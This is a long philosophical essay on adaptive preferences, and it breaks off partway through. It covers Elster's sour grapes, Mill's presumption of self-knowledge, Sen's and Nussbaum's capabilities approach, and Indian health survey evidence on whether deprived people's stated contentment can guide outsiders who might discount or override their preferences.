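# Adaptive preferences and the claim to know another person's interests better

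## The fox, the contented poor and the outsider's argument

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds partly because the alternatives were unavailable to her, or because she believed they were. People who cannot get a thing often stop wanting it, and people who live with very little often report that it is enough. The social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon in the early 1980s. Since then, philosophers, development economists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have argued over whether such preferences should count for less in judging what is good for the person who holds them, and whether anybody else may then act on a different view of her good.

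The usual illustration of adaptive preferences is one of Aesop's fables. A fox jumps at some grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off saying that they were not ripe anyway. In La Fontaine's French version, the fox is close to starving and the grapes look ripe, and the poet ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining.

Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife" has a human counterpart to the fox, in a passage that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum placed at the head of her chapter on adaptive preferences (Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*). A doctor is upset by how unsanitary the women's quarters of a household are. The wife later writes to her husband that the doctor was right about the rooms but wrong to think they were a constant source of pain to the women: "it rarely occurred to me that there was pain and deprivation in it." She explains that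 people who think little of themselves do not see neglect as unjust, and so it does not hurt them.

Both cases are a problem for the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. A preference, in the strict sense, is a ranking of one option above another, though writers on this subject often use the word for desires, values and commitments too. A person's interests are what is good for her, as distinct from what she wants and from what is good for other people. Many utilitarians, who judge arrangements by the welfare they produce, have measured people's interests by how far their preferences are satisfied. Elster pointed out in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that, on this measure, the fox loses no welfare when he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour.

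Suppose that before he jumps, the fox values the grapes at 1 and going without at 0, so keeping him from the grapes is a loss of 1 to him. Once he has decided that they are sour, he values them at −1, and keeping him from them is no loss. The same exclusion now looks harmless only because it changed his ranking, which is why Elster found it hard to see how the fox's preferences could justify the allocation. In the same way, a planner who spent money wherever it would satisfy the most wants would have left the wife's rooms as they were.

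Nussbaum calls the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes "subjective welfarism". The opposite extreme, which she calls "platonism", is the view that the fact that people want something has no bearing on whether it is good. She credits welfarists with respect for people and their choices, and platonists with a concern for justice in a world where power and greed often win. She thinks hardly anyone now holds either view without qualification. The hard question is how far to move from one towards the other, and on what grounds.

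The phrase "the contented poor" also covers much that is not adaptation. In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, published in Outlook India, the psychologist Robert Biswas-Diener described Kalpana, who lived with her family on a strip of Calcutta pavement, had lost two children to malnutrition and earned 200 rupees a week as a cleaner. His measures of wellbeing rated her "not unhappy", and his nearly 200 interviews with pavement dwellers and sex workers in the city produced scores around the neutral point, which is some way short of contentment. Kalpana also complained that the police might evict her and worried about the coming monsoon, so she plainly still preferred a secure and dry place to sleep. A tolerable wellbeing score does not show that a person has changed how she ranks her options.

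### Mill's presumption

Each adult is usually presumed to be the best judge of her own interests. John Stuart Mill gives the classic defence of this presumption in *On Liberty* (1859), restricting it to people of full age and ordinary understanding, and to conduct that need not affect anyone else. Within those limits, he argues, the person should make the final decision. He gives several reasons for this, and rejecting one does not require rejecting them all.

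Mill argues that a person has the largest stake in her own wellbeing, and that anyone else's interest in it is trifling by comparison unless they are strongly attached to her. She also has the best information, because even quite ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are "as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases" by people who see those cases only from the outside. Mill's strongest reason, in his own view, is that when the public interferes in personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. A majority that decides how a minority should live mostly consults its own likes and dislikes. One of his examples is the Puritans, who put down music, dancing and the theatre in New England and in Britain under the Commonwealth.

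In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin separated two kinds of argument in Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the absolute value of free choice. He argued that the utilitarian kind can establish only a presumption against interference, never an outright ban. Even if outsiders usually misjudge a person's interests, they may sometimes judge them correctly.

Adaptive preferences are a particular problem for the argument from information. Mill holds that a person knows her own feelings and circumstances better than others do, and Tagore's story supports this, since the wife knew what living in those rooms felt like and the doctor did not. But her knowledge may have been limited by her option set, meaning the options she could choose from or believed she could. If she had never lived anywhere else, knowing her own feelings would not have told her how she would feel in clean rooms.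 A philosopher reviewing Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls it a familiar point that choices show how people rank the options available to them but not how they would rank others.

So the presumption is weaker where a person has had little to compare her life with. It does not disappear, because the doctor knows no more about the wife just because she has not known other rooms, and Mill's complaint about outsiders who mistake their own tastes for other people's good still applies. Mill did not take every preference at face value either. Nussbaum counts his ideas about the sexes among the liberal sources of the thought that injustice and blind habit can deform what people want.

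### The argument in four premises

People who would set aside an adaptive preference usually move quickly from its history to a conclusion about what others may do. Written out, with "outsider" meaning anyone other than the person whose preference is in question (an official, an aid worker, a doctor, a philosopher or an AI system), the argument runs:

1. Constraint shaped this preference.
2. Preferences that constraint has shaped are poor guides to the person's interests, or are not her own.
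3. An outsider can tell which preferences these are, and what the person's interests are.
4. The outsider may therefore give the preference less weight, or act against it.

Line 4 makes a claim about permission that needs its own support, though the "therefore" makes it look like a mere conclusion. Each line can be true while the next is false.

It is easy to mistake resignation for an adaptive preference. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Hugh Breakey reconsiders Vasanti, a woman whom Nussbaum describes as having put up with an abusive marriage for years. He observes that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it and thought it part of a woman's lot. Constraint made her resigned, but it did not change how she ranked her options.

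A preference that constraint has shaped may still be a good guide to the person's interests. Most children who wish they could fly give up the wish because they can't, and Breakey notes that Nussbaum herself accepts that we are better off for it. He also imagines Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her as a child into relentless tennis practice. Grown up and free of them, Amy loves the game, and anyone who stopped her playing would do her real harm. Her history alone is no reason to distrust her preference. She is an easy case, though, because she now has other options and still picks tennis, a check that neither the fox's preference nor the wife's has had.

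Amy's case also shows that the two halves of premise 2 are separate claims. One could say that her love of tennis is not fully her own, given where it came from, and still agree that satisfying it is good for her. Theorists of adaptation divide along this line. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, notes that Elster's concept concerns how a preference forms and makes no reference to an objective notion of wellbeing, whereas the economist Amartya Sen worried about people in dire conditions who have learned to be pleased with little. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, prefers to define the problem by wellbeing, because she thinks that diagnosing defective autonomy is especially likely to lead others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates preferences that mislead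 us about a person's wellbeing from preferences that mislead us about what justice requires, and holds that only the former are irrational, so a woman may be quite reasonable in having modest wants and still be owed more than she asks for.

Even if premise 2 is true as a generalisation, an outsider may be unable to tell which preferences it applies to. People may say "I don't want to" out of settled taste, resignation, fear of a husband or sour grapes, and the words are the same in each case. Suppose 100 women in a district turn down a literacy class (the figures are invented), 30 because they have adapted to never having had the chance and 70 for reasons unrelated to constraint. An aid worker who classifies 80% of each group correctly will identify 24 of the 30 as having adapted, but also 14 of the 70. More than a third of the women she identifies, 14 of 38, have not adapted. If only 10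 of the 100 had adapted, she would identify 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. This is Mill's point that true presumptions can be misapplied to individual cases, and the problem gets worse as adaptation gets rarer.

The second half of premise 3 concerns knowledge of the person's interests, and an outsider can be right about some of these and wrong about others. Tagore's doctor was right that the rooms were unsanitary but wrong about what the women felt. If he had tried to relieve their pain, he would have been treating pain they did not have. Biswas-Diener, who went to Calcutta to measure wellbeing, writes that the people he interviewed there were not faring as badly as he had thought.

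Finally, even if the outsider knows everything that premise 3 claims, it does not follow that she may act on it. A woman may be certain, and correct, that her friend's engagement is a mistake and that the friend talked herself into it for lack of other offers, but this gives her no right to stop the wedding. Mill held that the errors a person makes against advice are far outweighed by the evil of letting others constrain him for his own good. Someone who thinks Mill overstated this, as a utilitarian might on Dworkin's reading, still has to show that interference in the particular case would do more good than harm.

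### From asking to overriding

Premise 4 does not distinguish between responses that affect the person very differently. For a woman who says she does not want to join the literacy class, the responses can be listed from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the aid worker does |
|---|---|
| Asking | Finds out why, and whether the woman would come at another hour or if her family had no objection |
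| Informing | Tells her what the class teaches and what earlier students went on to do |
| Adding options | Arranges childcare, or lessons at home |
| Giving less weight | Stops treating the refusal as good evidence that reading would do her no good, and leaves her free to stay away |
| Refusing to help | Will no longer read her letters aloud to her, so that she has a reason to learn |
| Overriding | Makes her food ration depend on attendance |

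The mild responses depend on very little of the four-premise argument. An aid worker can ask the woman about her preference without assuming anything about how she formed it, and asking is the obvious way to find out. Telling her about the class assumes only that she may not know about it. If she is offered childcare and lessons at home, she can still turn them down if she really does not want to read. The response in the fourth row is the first that relies on premises 1 to 3.

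That row describes "discounting", which means giving a stated preference less weight as evidence of a person's interests without yet acting against it. Overriding a preference means acting against it. Discounting is further from overriding than it looks, because it gives nobody a reason to believe the opposite of the stated preference. If Tagore's wife would have made no complaint about her rooms whether or not they were harming her, her silence was no evidence that they were good or bad for her. The doctor had to learn that from the state of the rooms and the health of the women in them.

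Breakey gives a reason to distinguish discounting a preference from overriding it even when the facts are not in doubt. He argues that an adapted preference should govern what others may do to the person who holds it, but is a poor basis for distributing opportunities to other people. Where conditions for working women are bad, a woman may sensibly decide that she would rather not have a job, and nobody may then push her into one. But her decision made sense because of her circumstances, and it is no reason to close jobs to her daughters, who may not face the same circumstances.

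Where paternalism begins on the scale depends on how it is defined. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, defines it as interference with another person, against her will, which the interferer defends or motivates by a claim that she will be better off or safer for it. By that definition, an aid worker who privately doubts the woman's refusal but leaves her alone has done nothing paternalistic. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper, uses a wider definition that covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty. The interferer need only act without her consent or with indifference to her values. On this account, an aid worker who, for the woman's own good, told her about the students who found work but not about those whose husbands beat them for attending could count as a paternalist on the second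 row of the table. An agency that replaced the woman's judgment with its own in deciding what she should receive could also be called paternalistic, even if it never forced her to do anything.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill limits the means we may use to influence someone whose conduct concerns only herself to "Advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance". Avoidance is a kind of refusal, so he does not rule out the fifth row altogether. But elsewhere in the book he says that we may favour others over such a person in optional kindnesses, "except those which tend to his improvement", so the aid worker could not offer lessons only to others because the woman had refused them. A refusal to help is also more severe when nobody else can help. If a neighbour will not read the woman's letters to her, she can ask another neighbour. If the aid worker is the only person for miles who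 can read, the woman must learn to read or leave her letters unread, and the refusal comes close to compulsion.

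## Sour grapes: Elster's account of how constraint changes what people want

Constraint can shape a preference in several different ways, and Elster's main contribution was to distinguish them. He first did so in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and reworked the chapter a year later for *Sour Grapes*. The fox's case raises a general question: why should the satisfaction of wants be the test of a just arrangement, if the process that shaped the wants has already pre-empted the choice? A town might ask its women to choose between a girls' school and a market hall. If growing up without a school has left them with no wish for one, the lack of a school has already determined how they will vote.

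Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation, and explains it as a way of relieving the strain of wanting many things that are out of reach. He compares it to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the way people relieve the discomfort of clashing attitudes. Elster says the change happens "behind my back", caused by a drive rather than by the person's decision or wish.

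### Processes that look like adaptation

Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he had hoped for. Elster describes three ways he might respond. He might tell himself that the top job was never worth having, which is adaptation. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is rationalisation, because he still wants the job but holds a comforting, false belief about why he did not get it. Or he might recognise his frustration, understand its cause, and arrange his life so that he enjoys the free time the lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning, meaning that people deliberately reshape their desires to fit what they can have. He associates it with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza, and thinks it can make people better off without making them less autonomous.

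By this division, the fox is a slightly awkward example of adaptive preference. The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, points out that the grapes are not sour, so the fox is making a mistake about them. A fox with a true adaptive preference would know that the grapes were sweet and no longer want them. Tasting one good grape would correct the first fox's mistake, but it might do nothing for a fox who has stopped caring about grapes. Similarly, someone could correct a woman who turns down a literacy class because she wrongly thinks reading is useless, but a woman who knows what reading is good for and does not want it has made no factual error.

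Elster also separates adaptation from precommitment, in which a person deliberately limits her own options. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their wants explain why they have fewer options, whereas in adaptation having fewer options explains the wants. Precommitment can lead to adaptation, since a couple who married to protect their love may later love each other only because leaving has become hard. Elster mentions people who refuse to marry for this reason.

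Counter-adaptive preferences also depend on the options available, but they lead a person to want what he lacks. For example, someone prefers London while he lives in Paris, and Paris once he has moved to London. Elster thinks these preferences are less troubling for ethics, because a person who gets over them gains both autonomy and satisfaction, while a person who gets over an adaptation may gain autonomy but become less satisfied.

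Learning from experience is harder to tell apart from adaptation, and the difference matters more, because Elster thinks learned preferences ought to count. In an example he takes from Sen, a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city for higher wages, but moves anyway and ends up preferring city life. He may have found out what the city is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster suggests imagining that the man goes back to the farm. He will go on preferring the city if he learned something, but will come to prefer the farm again if he only got used to city life. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addict's preferences don't reverse either, and further learning can reverse a learned preference.

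Elster bases a practical proposal on this case. A government could let people try alternatives without committing themselves, then give more weight to the preferences of those who know both sides. He insists that these would still be the preferences of the people concerned, "not of some superior body". But he thinks that people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would have less character, though they would be better informed when choosing between town and country.

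Finally, Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberate manipulation by other people. He quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he denies that this benefit explains the contentment. He thinks subjects become content because constant frustration would be intolerable to them. Following the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, he even doubts that rulers could produce such attitudes on purpose. That seems too strong as a general claim, given how schools and advertisers shape what people want, but his distinction does not depend on it. If a husband trains his wife to want nothing, he has manipulated her. If she stops wanting things because he always refuses them, she has adapted, though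 her stated wants could be the same in both cases.

### The fox's ratings before and after

Extending the fable slightly, with invented numbers, shows how adaptation affects a utilitarian calculation. A fox can eat one kind of fruit a day, and a farmer is thinking of fencing off his vine. The fence would be worth 2 to the farmer. The table gives the fox's ratings before the fence goes up, and afterwards if he adapts or if he plans his character.

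| The fox's ratings | Grapes | Raspberries | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fence | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| After it, if he adapts | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| After it, if he plans his character | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Before the fence goes up, the fox rates grapes at 10 and raspberries at 7, so losing access to the grapes would lower his utility by 3. The fence would raise the farmer's utility by 2. Total utility would fall by 1, so a utilitarian planner advises against the fence. Suppose the farmer builds it anyway and the fox adapts. When the planner reconsiders a year later, the fox rates grapes at 4 and would eat raspberries even if he could reach the vine. Removing the fence would not benefit him and would lower the farmer's utility by 2, so the planner advises keeping it.

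A planner who kept last year's figures could object that the fox used to get 10 a day and now gets 7. An ordinal utilitarian cannot compare the two numbers, because she works only with the order in which people rank things. She has an earlier ranking that counts against the fence and a later one that does not, and Elster complains that her theory gives her no way to choose between them. A cardinal utilitarian treats satisfaction as a quantity she can add and compare, so she can see that the adapted fox has lost 3 a day.

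Elster thinks the cardinal utilitarian makes a different mistake, which he illustrates with the Industrial Revolution. In a version with invented numbers, villagers with modest wants rate village life at 10 and life in a factory town at 8. After they move to the town, their wants grow, and they rate the town at 7, the village at 3, and a richer town that they cannot yet have at 9. Nobody wants to go back, though they were more satisfied in the village. The cardinal utilitarian compares 10 with 7 and must conclude that they should never have left. Elster finds this unacceptable because it would mean that even a tiny loss of satisfaction outweighs any gain in autonomy. He does not want society to solve its problems with tranquillisers, or people to tranquillise themselves by ceasing to want things.

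Elster admits a gap in his argument and leaves readers to judge how much it matters. The townspeople's frustration might come from unrealistic hopes and not from larger wants, and a utilitarian could fairly refuse to count frustration that rests on irrational beliefs. Research on American soldiers had found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by the excessive hopes that frequent promotions raise. Elster suggests that soldiers with real chances may instead have been released from sour grapes, but the correlation fits both explanations. His argument also relies on readers already thinking that autonomy is worth some unhappiness. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters will see no problem with the 10 and the 7.

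### Autonomy as what is left over

This account depends heavily on the idea of autonomous wants, which Elster says he cannot define. He can only list ways in which wants form non-autonomously, such as adaptation, manipulation and addiction, and he does not conclude that a want formed in none of these ways is autonomous. There may be other such processes that nobody has listed, so a want that passes every known check may still not be autonomous.

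Elster therefore looks for evidence that a particular want is not the result of adaptation. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity has not shaped her want. Breakey's tennis player, who loves the game now that nobody makes her play, passes this test. Elster also thinks that a person who wants many things beyond her reach evidently does not habitually adjust her wants to her options, which gives some reason to trust her when she says she is happy with something she could not have avoided. Kalpana's want for a secure and dry place to sleep would be some evidence of this kind. By the same reasoning, there is most reason to suspect adaptation when a person has few options and prefers one of them to everything she cannot have.

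Even then she may be a successful Stoic. Elster proposes, "quite tentatively", a condition on how rankings may change that would separate the Stoic from the fox. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets (his term for option sets). Let xP₁y mean that a person strictly prefers x to y when she can choose from S₁, and let P₂ be her strict preference when she can choose from S₂. The condition is that xP₁y and yP₂x should not both be true for any x and y in the global set, which includes the options she cannot have as well as those she can. No two options should swap places in her ranking merely because the options available to her changed.

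Preferences may fade into indifference, because there is no point in making fine distinctions among things one cannot have. Indifference may also become preference once the choice is real. In the table, the fox who plans his character meets the condition because he used to prefer grapes to raspberries and is now indifferent between them. The fox who adapts fails it because he has moved grapes from first place to last. Elster would be even more suspicious of a fox who lost the grapes and then also began to prefer strawberries to raspberries, since losing the grapes has no bearing on which berry is nicer.

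Elster gives the example of a free man who ranks his freedom first, life as a prisoner in a concentration camp second, and life as a camp guard last. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. His favourite option is available to him in both situations, so counting his satisfied wants would not reveal a problem. The reversal in his ranking reveals the adaptation. If he had become indifferent between freedom and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have called it a truly Stoic mastery of self.

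The condition is hard to use on real people because it needs a ranking from before the constraint as well as one from after it. Tagore's wife may never have lived in better rooms, and an aid worker who first meets a woman when she is 40 knows only her later ranking. Elster accepts a version of this point and concludes that "ethics needs history". The condition also flags people who have only learned something, such as the labourer who discovered that he likes the city, so it has to be combined with a test of whether the new ranking would survive a return to the old options. And it does not flag a girl who longed to go to university, found that she could not, and now does not care either way. Her preference has faded into indifference, as the Stoic's has, though she never set out to master her desires.

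Mongin's (1991) criticism of Elster's method in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* helps explain these limits. Elster distinguishes a thin theory of rationality, which requires only that a person's choices be consistent given her preferences and options, from a broad theory, which also judges whether her beliefs and desires are reasonable. Mongin observes that Elster usually tries to build the broad theory by departing as little as possible from the thin one, and finds the results less informative than one would hope. For example, Elster uses the condition on rankings to judge whether a preference is autonomous, which is a question for the broad theory, but the condition refers only to rankings and option sets. It therefore misses the difference between the girl and the Stoic, which lies in how each of them came to stop caring.

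### Where adaptation ends and character planning begins

Elster himself says that, in the general case, one can tell adaptation from character planning only by looking at the process. The question is then what to look for. Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster fails to explain why. Elster's text suggests three ways to distinguish adaptation from character planning, but all of them have difficulties.

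One way to distinguish adaptation from deliberate character planning is by the result. Elster remarks that adaptation usually makes people think worse of what they cannot have, while character planners aim to think better of what they can have. He adds that adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people more modest than their situation requires. But these are tendencies, so they cannot define the difference. A man in a mediocre marriage could dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or on the merits of his wife, and might do either without noticing. The two may also be indistinguishable if one can observe only how a person ranks the options. If a fox rates grapes at 10 and raspberries at 7, it ends up indifferent between them whether it lowers grapes to 7 or raises raspberries to 10.

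Elster also contrasts adaptation, which is causal, with character planning, which is intentional. But as Mongin notes, Elster accepts the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that a person's reasons for acting are also causes of her action. Planned changes of character therefore have causes too, so having a cause cannot be what is wrong with adaptation. Elster may mean that adaptation bypasses the person's reasons, but so does acquiring a taste for coriander by growing up with it, and few people would say that this makes anyone less autonomous.

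The remaining possibility is that a drive produces adaptation, whereas the character planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what desires to have. Elster relies on this contrast most, but he concedes that second-order desires can also be non-autonomous, such as those of somebody addicted to will-power. If constraint can shape a woman's wish for education, it can presumably shape her wish not to have that wish. Colburn cites several philosophers who have raised similar doubts about theories that base autonomy on second-order endorsement.

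Colburn's own answer is covert influence. An influence on a preference is covert when it explains the preference and the person is necessarily unaware that it does. Ordinary ignorance is not enough, since people don't know where many of their tastes come from and could find out without those tastes changing. A fox who thought "I call these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" could hardly go on thinking them sour. A character planner can admit that she is trying to enjoy raspberries because she can't reach the grapes, without harming the project. Colburn holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what to value, and covert influence interferes with that because nobody can decide on the basis of an explanation that has to stay hidden from her. He draws on Roger Crisp's work on persuasive advertising, where a buyer's desire may depend on an unconscious association that she would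 find ridiculous if she noticed it.

On this account, only the decision to change has to be open. Colburn allows that a person who failed to reshape her desires on her own could ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it and still be planning her own character.

This is a better account of what is wrong with sour grapes than any of Elster's three, and an aid worker can apply it by putting the suspected explanation to the woman and seeing whether her preference survives. But a person who has adapted will often deny the explanation, and so will a person who never cared for the thing.

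Colburn's account also leaves a hard case unresolved. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman worried that Elster could not separate character planning from what Zimmerman calls self-abnegation, in which a person with very few options deliberately tries to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Suppose a woman knows that her family will never let her study, and trains herself not to want to because the wanting hurts. She is fully aware of what she is doing and why, so there is no covert influence. Colburn says only that an autonomous preference must be free of covert influence, and leaves open whether that is enough. He is therefore not committed to calling her autonomous, but he needs a further reason to say that she is not.

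In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens distinguished the two by whether the person ends up with consistent preferences, as a character planner does and a person with sour grapes does not. His explanation relies on the difference between types of things and particular instances, or tokens, of them. Suppose a law firm rejects a woman, and she then says that she would not want to work there. If she still wants interesting cases, good pay and a short journey to work, and knows that the firm offers all of these, her preferences are inconsistent, because she has changed her mind about one job but not about the reasons that made it attractive. A character planner would have changed those reasons too, perhaps by coming to care less about pay, so that her new view of the job followed from her other values.

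An outsider could check for this inconsistency without knowing the person's history, which is an advantage over Elster's and Colburn's conditions. She would only have to ask the woman about jobs in general and then about that firm. But Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to look at the content of preferences and so overlooked important kinds of adaptation. Colburn sets Bovens's proposal aside for the same reason. If the woman met with rejection for 20 years, she might gradually stop caring about pay and interesting work as well, without ever deciding to, and her preferences would be consistent again. An outsider who relied on consistency would then doubt her preferences after the first rejection, when she still half wants the job, but not 20 years later.

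## Contentment under deprivation in the capabilities approach

A person who has adapted completely may have consistent preferences, and nobody may know what she wanted before. Amartya Sen avoids this difficulty by suggesting, in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), that we judge how her life is going by what she is able to do or be rather than by what she wants. For example, we would ask whether she can be well nourished, avoid preventable illness, read and write, or appear in public without shame. A functioning is something she actually does or is, and a capability is a real opportunity to do or be it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who has no food may be equally hungry, but only the first could have eaten. This way of judging lives and policies is called the capabilities approach, and Martha Nussbaum has developed her own version of it.

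### Why a contented person can be badly off

Sen's argument against measuring wellbeing by happiness or satisfied desire starts from people who see no prospect of a better life. They may be used to inequality, know of no alternative, or accept the established order as legitimate. They have reason to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this spares them constant disappointment. Adjusting in this way makes them less unhappy but does not change their food, health or working hours. A measure based on happiness or desire therefore understates their deprivation. Sen concludes that an underfed and overworked person is deprived, whatever such a measure shows.

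Unlike Elster, Sen does not need to know whether a person's wants are autonomous to judge how well off the person is. A Stoic who trains himself to be happy on one meal a day is as malnourished as a man who, without noticing, stopped wanting more, and a happiness survey would not detect this in either of them.

A hedonist, who thinks that only happiness matters in itself, can partly reply that malnutrition shortens lives, so a count of happiness over whole lives would include some of the harm that a survey on a single day misses. That count would include much less of the harm of never learning to read if the person did not mind. Sen relies here on readers agreeing that never learning to read is still a loss, and a hedonist can disagree without contradiction. Sen allows that the capability to be happy may be one of the capabilities that matter, but not that happiness can measure all the others.

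Sen was also answering writers who doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in some traditional societies. They had observed that a rural Indian woman might find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen took the observation seriously but rejected the conclusion. Such perceptions vary within a society and can change sharply when the position of women becomes a political issue or when women start to earn money outside the home. Illness also harms a woman whether or not she has a view about her welfare. A woman who never considers her own share will not ask for a larger one, so her way of thinking helps the inequality last.

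He used a model of household bargaining to explain this. A husband and wife both gain by living together, but they have to divide the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed the division that makes the product of the two people's gains as large as possible, and Sen suggested that in a household the relevant gains might be the ones that people perceive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a couple has 120 rupees to divide and would have nothing if they separated. If each cares only about their own share, Nash's solution gives them 60 each. Now suppose that the wife counts each rupee her husband receives as worth a quarter of a rupee to her, while he still counts only his own. The solution gives her 40 and him 80. (Her perceived gain is 40 + 20 = 60, and 60 × 80 = 4,800, whereas an equal split yields only 75 × 60 = 4,500.)

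The wife may be quite content with her 40 rupees, and she may be getting what she wants, but she still has less to eat. Sen distinguishes a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing all her goals, which may include her family's welfare.

Sen warns against taking a lack of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. Some of his evidence of inequality did not depend on interviews. In the mid-1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in the less developed countries as a whole. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had had Africa's ratio of women to men. These figures are strong evidence of neglect, but we cannot tell from them whether the neglected women were content.

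### Widows, widowers and two Indian states

People's contentment with their health can be checked against other evidence about their bodies. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) reported the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen used the survey to compare how widows and widowers described their own health. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, and no widow called her health indifferent. Similar proportions of each group said that they were ill, so almost the whole gap came from "indifferent", a vaguer word that leaves people more freedom to decide what is worth complaining about.

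Sen thought that the widows had come to expect little, not that they were healthier. This fits the economist Robert Jensen's description of Indian widows as often unwelcome at social events and religious festivals because others think they bring bad luck. Spending data are less clear. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) found no evidence, on the standard measures of household spending per head, that widows were concentrated in poor households. But a household average cannot show whether the widow gets her share of the food, and Sen had found a bias against women in nutrition and medical care within Indian families.

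The Singur answers alone are weak evidence of adaptation. Widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowers may have been older or sicker than most. A widow may also have been reluctant to complain to an official. If she privately thought her health was poor and wanted it to be better, her preferences had not adapted.

In *Health* (2002), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Sen contrasted the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors and pathologists. He mainly compared the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar. Kerala had the longest life expectancy in India, about 74, and almost all its young people could read, but it also had the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools, poor medical services and much shorter lives, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness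 than Keralans. Ranking the three populations by self-reported illness would therefore make Bihar the healthiest and the United States the least healthy.

Some of this difference is probably real, because Kerala has more old people and old people have more chronic illness. A better test would compare people in similar physical condition. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey that recorded disabilities and other signs of ill health alongside people's ratings of their own health. They found that the region where women lived generally had a significant effect on how they perceived their health. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic tests and concluded that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung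 disease.

Researchers disagree about whether poorer Indians generally underreport illness. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates suggest that poorer Indians are sicker. But *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* tested Sen's view on national surveys and found that people with no education reported more illness and worse health than the best educated, as one would expect if the reports were roughly accurate. *In general, how do you feel today?* adds that self-reports are valuable because people's perceptions of their health largely determine whether they seek treatment. Reliability may also depend on the question asked, since Onur and Velamuri point out that people's ratings of their overall health predict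 mortality reliably, even though their reports of particular diseases are unreliable.

The evidence from health surveys has more to do with beliefs than with preferences. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a man in Bihar who has never seen a doctor will not report it. He still prefers health to illness, and a doctor could correct him with a single reading. Sen calls such a judgment "positionally objective", meaning that anyone in the same position, with the same schooling and lack of doctors, could reasonably make it. Like the fox who thinks the grapes are sour, the man is wrong about a fact. The surveys give good grounds for not using complaints as the only measure of illness, but they are much weaker evidence that deprived people stop wanting to be well.

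### Jayamma and Vasanti

Nussbaum's cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000), and in the paper on adaptive preferences drawn from it, come closer to showing a change in what people want. Vasanti, the woman in Breakey's example of resignation, lived in Ahmedabad with a violent husband who drank. While she was with him, she did not think of the abuse as a violation of her rights. She left him, got help from her brothers, and later borrowed from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation that lends to poor working women. By the time Nussbaum met her, she firmly believed that women should have credit and work of their own.

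Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, leaving her to support the children as well as do the housework. Jayamma did not protest about either arrangement, and, as Nussbaum describes her, she did not see them as wrong, only as the way things were. SEWA's loans had given Vasanti an alternative, but Jayamma had none at the kiln, so there is no later opinion about her pay to compare with the earlier one.

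Nussbaum adds the example of a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme to raise women's awareness, they began to protest to local officials and demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

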